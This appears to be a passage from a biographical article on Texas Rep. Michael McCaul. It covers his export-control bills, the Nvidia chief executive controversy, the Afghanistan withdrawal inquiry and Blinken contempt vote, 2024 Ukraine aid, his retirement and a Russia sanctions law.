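*McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026) says the bill would "enforce" a presumption of denial for sensitive technology. Under that standard, officials presume they will refuse a license unless the exporter gives them a good reason to approve it. BIS already applies the standard to some exports, but companies and Congress often can't tell what counts as a good reason.

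The bill does less than that description suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department 90 days to publish the factors officers should weigh when the presumption applies, but does not extend the presumption to any new product or buyer. It would not have stopped the Nvidia sales, though it might have made the administration's reasons for them easier to challenge.

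The other main provisions are about who knows the rules and who helps write them:

- **Private letters.** BIS can restrict a company's sales at once by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did to Nvidia in 2022. A competitor may not get one. The bill would send license applications under these letters through the normal review by other departments. Once BIS granted a license, it would have 60 days to publish the letter or a matching rule, or the letter would lapse.
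- **Outside advisers.** Industry specialists, academics and national security experts would each get a third of the seats on BIS's technical advisory committees. McCaul complained that only industry had been represented.
- **Chip factories.** The Commerce Department would have to review a January 2025 rule meant to stop Chinese companies from secretly ordering advanced chips from foreign factories, and report to Congress on how well it works.

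McCaul said the bill would force private letters into the open. But in the text as introduced, the 60-day deadline runs from when BIS grants a license, so a letter that led only to refusals might never have to be made public. If BIS missed the deadline, the restriction itself would end, even though the bill was meant to tighten controls.

The committee approved an amended version 43–1. In late August, Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, still listed that approval as the bill's latest action. Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, have introduced a Senate version. In June McCaul also tried to attach the bill to a larger one, apparently the annual defense bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His amendment no longer guaranteed equal shares on the advisory committees. The defense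 bill is probably the best remaining route for his proposal, if negotiators accept it.

At the same markup, McCaul spoke in favor of the MATCH Act, sponsored by Michael Baumgartner of Washington. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match US limits on selling chipmaking tools to China. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign tools that contain American technology.

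McCaul told the committee that Trump's first administration had secured an "ironclad" signed agreement from the Dutch and Japanese to keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, away from China. He said he had been part of it, and that the allies had then failed to follow Biden's controls. This is only partly right. Under US pressure, the Dutch did hold back the most advanced machines made by the Dutch company ASML from 2019, but no signed agreement from that time seems to be public. The Japanese company he named, Tokyo Electron, doesn't make lithography machines. Both countries restricted more chipmaking tools in 2023, but their rules left gaps that American toolmakers have complained about ever since.

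### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman. US intelligence believed she might be a Chinese intelligence asset, according to ABC News' *'I don't think it was'* (2026). She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. Eleven days later, on November 23, the board reinstated him. It cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" and said it was confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump took credit for the decision.

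McCaul criticized Trump's intervention on ABC that Sunday. He said he would not have done it, called it unprecedented for a president and, when pressed, said it was not appropriate. He thought Trump was worried mainly about the economy and the stock market. He also accused Huang of "borderline espionage," for which there is no public proof. Administration officials had told the board that Huang was not facing criminal charges, according to ABC's sources.

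Trump said a "very thorough investigation" had found that Huang showed bad judgment but did nothing wrong. The next day, his attorney general, Todd Blanche, cast doubt on this by asking reporters what there had been to investigate. Warner, now the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on CBS that the FBI still had open investigations involving the businesswoman and that it was too early to clear Huang (transcript in Christopher, 2026, *Face The Nation 12-06-2026*).

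On December 1 members of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China questioned Huang in private for about 12 hours. He said he did not believe the woman was a spy, that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws, and that it had not knowingly diverted chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). He also denied giving her confidential information. But he repeatedly said he didn't know or couldn't remember, and Mast accused him of "willful blindness." CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) pointed out that in earlier years Huang had confidently said nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China.

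Two days later he was the only witness at a public Senate hearing on export controls. Warner said afterward that he did not believe Huang had been unaware of chips reaching China. A classified session was planned for December 10.

McCaul taped his own CBS interview on the day of the Senate hearing. According to ChinaTechNews, he said he had met Huang privately and warned him about the chips. He alleged that Nvidia had sold them through a shell company run by a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. He expected the affair to help export control bills because Democrats wanted answers from the president and Republicans wanted to fix the system. The interviewer, Margaret Brennan, pointed out that enforcing any new law would still be up to the president, and McCaul agreed. Bills that don't pass by January 3, 2027, when McCaul's term ends, will lapse.

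## Leading Foreign Affairs and leaving Congress, 2019–2026

As chair of Foreign Affairs in 2023 and 2024, McCaul used his subpoena power mainly to investigate the Biden administration's withdrawal from Afghanistan. He also often worked with the administration, especially on aid to Ukraine. According to Roll Call's *Texas Rep. Michael McCaul will not seek reelection in 2026* (2025), nearly 30 committee bills, most of them bipartisan, became law while he was chair. He also helped pass measures to ease defense cooperation with Australia and Britain under the AUKUS pact, one of Biden's priorities.

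### The Afghanistan inquiry

The United States pulled its last troops out of Afghanistan in August 2021, after almost 20 years of war. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15, while thousands of Americans and Afghan allies were still trying to leave. On August 26 a suicide bomber at the airport's Abbey Gate killed more than 180 people, including 13 US service members.

McCaul began investigating the Afghanistan withdrawal as ranking member, without subpoena power, and published an interim report in August 2022. According to the Republican staff's account of their methods (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024), the committee under its Democratic chair, Gregory Meeks, held one hearing on Afghanistan and conducted no transcribed interviews.

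McCaul's first big fight as chairman was over a cable from the Kabul embassy. Twenty-three staff members had sent it on July 13, 2021, through the State Department's dissent channel, which lets diplomats disagree with policy in confidence. They warned that Afghan forces could collapse soon after the Americans left and urged the department to speed up the evacuation. McCaul subpoenaed the cable in March 2023. Secretary of State Antony Blinken refused to hand it over, arguing that diplomats would stop using the channel if Congress could read their messages. The department offered a briefing and a summary instead.

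McCaul scheduled a contempt vote for that May and dropped it when the department let him and Meeks read the cable with the signers' names removed. The rest of the committee got access in June. This was a reasonable outcome for both sides, since McCaul wanted to read the warning and Blinken mostly wanted to protect the people who wrote it. The cable is less damning than its reputation, since Blinken told Congress in 2021 that the signers worried about what would happen after the withdrawal and did not predict that Kabul would fall during it. Still, they had asked for faster preparations a month before the government needed them.

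In July 2023 McCaul issued another subpoena, for files from the State Department's own review of the withdrawal. The department had published only 24 of the review's 87 pages. He eventually got interview notes from the review after threatening contempt again. The committee also interviewed 18 officials and held public hearings. At one in March 2024, the retired generals Mark Milley and Kenneth McKenzie said the State Department had ordered the evacuation too late.

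The committee's Republicans released their final report, *Willful Blindness*, in September 2024, eight weeks before the presidential election. They reached three main conclusions:

- **The decision.** Biden withdrew because he had long wanted to, whatever the conditions on the ground. NTD's *Republicans, Democrats on House Foreign Affairs Panel Issue Dueling Afghanistan Withdrawal Reports* (2024) quotes the finding that security, the 2020 deal with the Taliban and the advice of senior aides and allies did not drive his choice.
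- **The planning.** The administration had "the information and opportunity" to prepare for the Afghan government's collapse, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Releases Historic, Comprehensive Report on Biden-Harris Administration’s Afghanistan Withdrawal* (2024). Officials kept the embassy open and put off the evacuation until the Taliban had almost reached Kabul.
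- **The public statements.** Officials misled Americans throughout and sometimes lied. On its page about the inquiry, the House Foreign Affairs Committee blames most of this on the National Security Council and its head, Jake Sullivan.

The planning charge has the best support, because it rests partly on what the two generals who ran the military side said. The charge of lying is harder to prove. Biden was badly wrong when he told reporters in July 2021 that a complete Taliban takeover was very unlikely. But US intelligence had not expected Kabul to fall so quickly either, so much of what officials said could have been bad forecasting.

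Democrats called the report cherry-picked and published a memorandum of their own. They objected mainly that it placed too little blame on Donald Trump. In February 2020 his administration had signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, Qatar, without the Afghan government. The agreement committed the United States to leave Afghanistan by May 2021 and provided for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners. The Biden White House said its choices were "severely constrained" by what it had inherited, according to The Texas Tribune's *Austin congressman leads GOP rebuke of Biden administration’s Afghanistan withdrawal* (2024). The news site NOTUS also noted in *House Republicans Put Biden at the Center of Their Afghanistan Withdrawal Report* that the Republicans had largely left out Trump's role.

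The House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority answered in *Myth vs. Fact* (2024), which said the Doha deal was conditional on the Taliban cutting ties with al-Qaeda, stopping attacks on US and coalition troops, reducing violence against Afghan forces and starting negotiations. By late 2020 the Taliban were not meeting these conditions, so Trump kept 2,500 troops in Afghanistan until he left office.

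That answer leaves out how the troop level fell to 2,500. The United States had about 13,000 troops in Afghanistan when it signed the Doha deal. Trump kept cutting and ordered the last reduction, from about 4,500, in November 2020, when by the committee's own account the Taliban were already in breach. Biden was legally free to keep troops there, but he would have had only a small force against an enemy that had mostly avoided attacking Americans because it expected them to leave. McKenzie, whom Republicans cited on the late evacuation, had also testified in 2021 that the deal badly damaged Afghan morale.

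The State Department's review, probably the fairest short verdict, found that senior officials in both administrations had given too little thought to the worst case. McCaul's inquiry added a lot of detail about this failure in the Biden administration and much less about it in Trump's.

### The contempt vote

Blinken had testified to Congress about Afghanistan several times, but McCaul wanted him to answer questions about the finished report. On September 3, 2024, McCaul subpoenaed him to appear later that month. When it was clear that Blinken would not come on the scheduled date, McCaul announced a contempt markup for September 19, then moved it to September 24.

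Blinken wrote that he was willing to testify and had offered "several reasonable alternatives" to dates that conflicted with his diplomatic work, according to ABC News' *House Republicans move to hold Blinken in contempt over Afghanistan testimony*. McCaul replied that he had waited four months for Blinken to name a day in September. Blinken was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly on the day of the vote.

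The committee voted 26–25 along party lines to recommend that the House hold Blinken in contempt. Republicans said they were defending the committee's subpoena power and seeking accountability for the troops killed at Abbey Gate, while Democrats called the vote a political stunt, according to Roll Call's *House Foreign Affairs votes to recommend holding Blinken in contempt* (2024).

The full House never voted on the contempt recommendation, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Blinken was therefore never held in contempt of Congress, though some accounts of McCaul's career suggest otherwise. The day after the markup, the House passed a nonbinding resolution, 219–194, condemning Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials over the withdrawal. Blinken testified before McCaul's committee on December 11, five weeks after the election. He defended the decision to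 leave, pointed to the Doha deal and expressed regret to the families of the dead.

Blinken testified in December, which fits both his claim that he would testify on another date and Republicans' suspicion that he wanted to wait until after the election. McCaul's timing also raises suspicion of electoral motives, since he published the report and demanded the testimony in the last two months of the presidential campaign.

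### The 2024 aid to Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan

On Ukraine McCaul's main opponents were in his own party. He was among the first American lawmakers to visit the region after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and he spent much of the next two years complaining that Biden was too slow to send better weapons. Congress at first agreed with him almost unanimously. Then House Republicans began to change their minds:

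| House vote | Money for Ukraine | Result | Republicans for | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | About $40 billion | 368–57 | 149 | 57 |
| September 2023 | $300 million | 311–117 | 101 | 117 |
| April 2024 | About $61 billion | 311–112 | 101 | 112 |

Most of the shift among House Republicans against Ukraine aid had happened by September 2023, when a majority of them voted against a sum that was tiny by the standards of the war. McCaul and his allies made no net gain over the next seven months, but they kept 101 Republican votes for a bill about 200 times as large. In April 2024 he told an interviewer that Russian propaganda had infected a good part of his party's base. This was a poor way to persuade opponents of the aid, who had arguments unrelated to Russian propaganda.

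The bigger obstacle was getting a House vote. The Senate had passed a $95 billion package for Ukraine, Israel and Asia in February 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson refused to bring it to the floor. Johnson had voted against Ukraine aid before he became speaker, and a single member could now force a vote on removing him. McCaul and other Republican chairs of national security committees spent weeks urging him to act, while Ukraine ran short of ammunition.

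Johnson eventually split the package into four bills, so that members could vote for aid to Israel and against aid to Ukraine. McCaul sponsored the fourth, the 21st Century Peace through Strength Act. It included the TikTok law, new sanctions on Iranian oil, Hamas and fentanyl traffickers, and limits on selling Americans' personal data to foreign adversaries. It contained no aid and was meant partly to make the other three bills easier for Republicans to accept.

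It also included the REPO for Ukrainians Act, which McCaul had introduced in 2023. The act let the president confiscate about $5 billion in Russian state assets frozen in the United States and use them to help Ukraine. Johnson had publicly praised the idea before he agreed to a vote, because it let him say that Russia would pay some of the bill. The $5 billion was a small share of the roughly $300 billion that Western countries had frozen, most of it in Europe. Biden left office without confiscating any of the Russian assets.

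The House voted on all four bills on April 20:

| Bill | Approximate value | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | $61 billion | 311–112 |
| Israel and humanitarian aid | $26 billion | 366–58 |
| Taiwan and the Indo-Pacific | $8 billion | 385–34 |
| McCaul's security bill | None | 360–58 |

Every Democrat who voted on the Ukraine bill supported it. The day before, more Democrats than Republicans had voted for the rule that brought the package to the floor, although the minority almost always opposes such rules. The Senate passed the combined package 79–18 on April 23, and Biden signed it the next day. In May most Democrats joined most Republicans to block an attempt to remove Johnson.

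McCaul deserves credit for the result, but it is hard to say how much. Johnson also had intelligence briefings showing how badly the war was going, and Democrats were ready to supply the votes. McCaul told The Texas Tribune that the speaker "really put his speakership on the line" and later admitted he expected to lose the job.

### Munich, Iraq and the case for restraint

In the debate McCaul asked members whether they wanted to be Winston Churchill or Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938. His basic argument about foreign policy is that aggressors who meet no resistance go on to take more, so it is easier to stop them early than to fight them later. He applies it to China and Iran too. He told The Texas Tribune that American withdrawal from the world "didn't work in 1939," and his father's Second World War uniform hangs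 above his desk.

JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, was the best-known Republican on the other side. He argued in April 2024 that American factories could not make enough shells and air defense missiles for Ukraine, however much Congress spent, and that Ukraine didn't have enough soldiers to retake its lost land. He concluded that Washington should push for a negotiated peace and keep its scarce weapons for its own defense and for Asia. Vance also objected to the historical comparison, saying he had heard much the same arguments for invading Iraq in 2003 and had been wrong to believe them.

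McCaul was not in Congress for the 2002 vote to authorize the Iraq war, but he later voted against withdrawing the troops. He now says, though, that "we should probably never have gone into Iraq" and that the wars after September 11 were badly run. He also told the Tribune that he understands why people who grew up during those wars distrust foreign commitments.

McCaul can hold both views without contradicting himself. The United States invaded Iraq, which had not attacked it, but it helped Ukraine resist an invasion by sending weapons and no troops to fight. Still, if comparisons to Munich helped build support for a war he now regrets, such a comparison isn't enough to justify aid. Supporters of aid also have to show that the particular enemy wants to go further and that the aid would work.

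The 2024 aid has a mixed record on the second of these. It very likely prevented serious Ukrainian losses that year, but it did not force Russia to settle, and the war was still going on more than two years later. McCaul told the Tribune there was "no question" that without the bill Russia would have been occupying Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia and threatening the Baltic states by 2025. Nobody can know that, and it seems doubtful. Russia would have had to conquer all of southern Ukraine before it could reach Moldova by land, and it was taking months to capture single towns in the east.

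### Losing the chair and leaving Congress

When House Republicans removed Kevin McCarthy as speaker in October 2023, some Texas colleagues wanted McCaul to run for the post. He declined, saying that his committee work mattered more at that moment and that he didn't want to be at the mercy of "eight members" who might turn on him over Ukraine.

The six-year limit was due to end McCaul's time as chair in January 2025. He asked party leaders for a waiver to stay on in the 119th Congress, but withdrew the request "out of respect" for the party's rules after Trump won the November 2024 election. (Roll Call gives the Congress as the 117th, which had ended in January 2023.) In December 2024 the party's Steering Committee chose Brian Mast, an Army veteran who had lost both legs in Afghanistan, and he took over in January 2025. Mast was closer to Trump than McCaul was and more skeptical of aid to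 Ukraine.

There were also rumors that McCaul would get a senior job in the new administration. According to Roll Call, the invitation never came.

On September 14, 2025, McCaul announced on ABC's *This Week* that he would not run again and was "looking for a new challenge." He told The Texas Tribune that he had already led both of his committees for as long as the rules allowed, and that some members don't know how to let go of power. He said he preferred to "go out on top" and hoped to work on national security and foreign policy outside Congress. He also complained that the House had become meaner and less willing to work across party lines.

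Reporters put more weight on his party. Roll Call argued that his record of working with Democrats made him an odd fit for the Trump administration, and that his support for Ukraine probably hurt his prospects there and in the House. McCaul did not give this as his reason for leaving. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the term limit would have ended his time as chair under any president, but a party that still shared his views might have offered him another role. Fear of losing his seat can't have been much of a factor, since Trump had carried the district by 25 points in 2024.

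### The last term: sanctions and Russian diesel

McCaul spent much of his final term on a Russia sanctions bill. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had worked on it for more than a year, despite resistance from the White House, and announced a deal with the administration shortly before his death in July 2026. The Senate passed it 86–11 in early August. On August 10, McCaul introduced a House version, H.R. 10076, with the Democrat Steny Hoyer and 16 other cosponsors. He said he had promised Graham months earlier that he would introduce it (Office of Marcy Kaptur, *Kaptur, McCaul, Hoyer, Wilson, Colleagues Introduce the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia*, 2026).

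The sanctions text in McCaul's H.R. 10076 became law through a different bill. The Senate had put identical text into H.R. 5334, an unrelated House bill, and the House Rules Committee's *Senate amendment to H.R. 5334* (2026) shows that this version went to the House floor. The House passed it unchanged on September 16, by 262–159, so it could go straight to the president, and Trump signed it two days later, according to CBS News' *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham* (2026). McCaul can fairly say that his proposal is now law, but he can't claim to have written most of it, because Graham and other senators had settled the wording before he introduced it.

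The act targets Russian banks, oligarchs, arms suppliers and the "shadow fleet" of tankers that evades existing sanctions on Russian oil. It bans new American investment in Russia and extends older sanctions on Iran through 2031. It authorizes tariffs of up to 500% on Russian goods and up to 100% on goods from the biggest buyers of Russian energy and the countries that do most to help Moscow evade sanctions. The president can end the Russia sanctions only after certifying that Russia has stopped fighting and signed a peace agreement that Ukraine accepts, according to RFE/RL's *US House Launches Push For Sweeping Russia, Iran Sanctions Bill* (2026).

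Only seven House Republicans voted against the sanctions act, compared with 112 against the Ukraine bill two years earlier. The act contained no money for Ukraine and Trump supported it, so the vote does not show that Republicans had returned to McCaul's views. This time most of the opposition came from Democrats, who objected to giving Trump more power over tariffs. Roll Call's *Robust House majority backs sanctions on Russia and Iran* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, also warned of "loopholes" that would let Trump avoid imposing the sanctions at all.

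Three weeks after the signing, Trump announced that Russian President Vladimir Putin had agreed to supply millions of tons of diesel to American and world markets. The Treasury Department issued a temporary license for the sales. Diesel cost more than $6 a gallon in the United States, and the midterm elections were less than a month away. McCaul wrote on X that he understood the wish to lower prices but feared that lifting sanctions on Russian oil would "fund the Kremlin's war machine," according to a Newsweek story reproduced on VoteWiser's *Michael McCaul*.

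Ventura (2026), in *Republicans Denounce Trump’s Diesel Deal With Russia’s Putin Amid Mounting Backlash*, reported that four Republican senators and three Democrats also objected. They said in a joint statement that Congress had banned Russian energy imports in 2022 and meant the ban to last until Russia ended its aggression. Trump replied that he had made the right choice, according to ABC News' *Trump stands by Russia diesel plan despite backlash* (2026). Jeffries had a point about how much the sanctions would depend on the president's willingness to use them. McCaul had run into the same problem with export controls on chips.

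McCaul endorsed Chris Gober, a Republican election lawyer who has represented Elon Musk's political action committee, as his successor. Texas Republicans had redrawn the 10th District again in 2025, but it remained safe for the party. Trump would have won the new version by 23 points in 2024.
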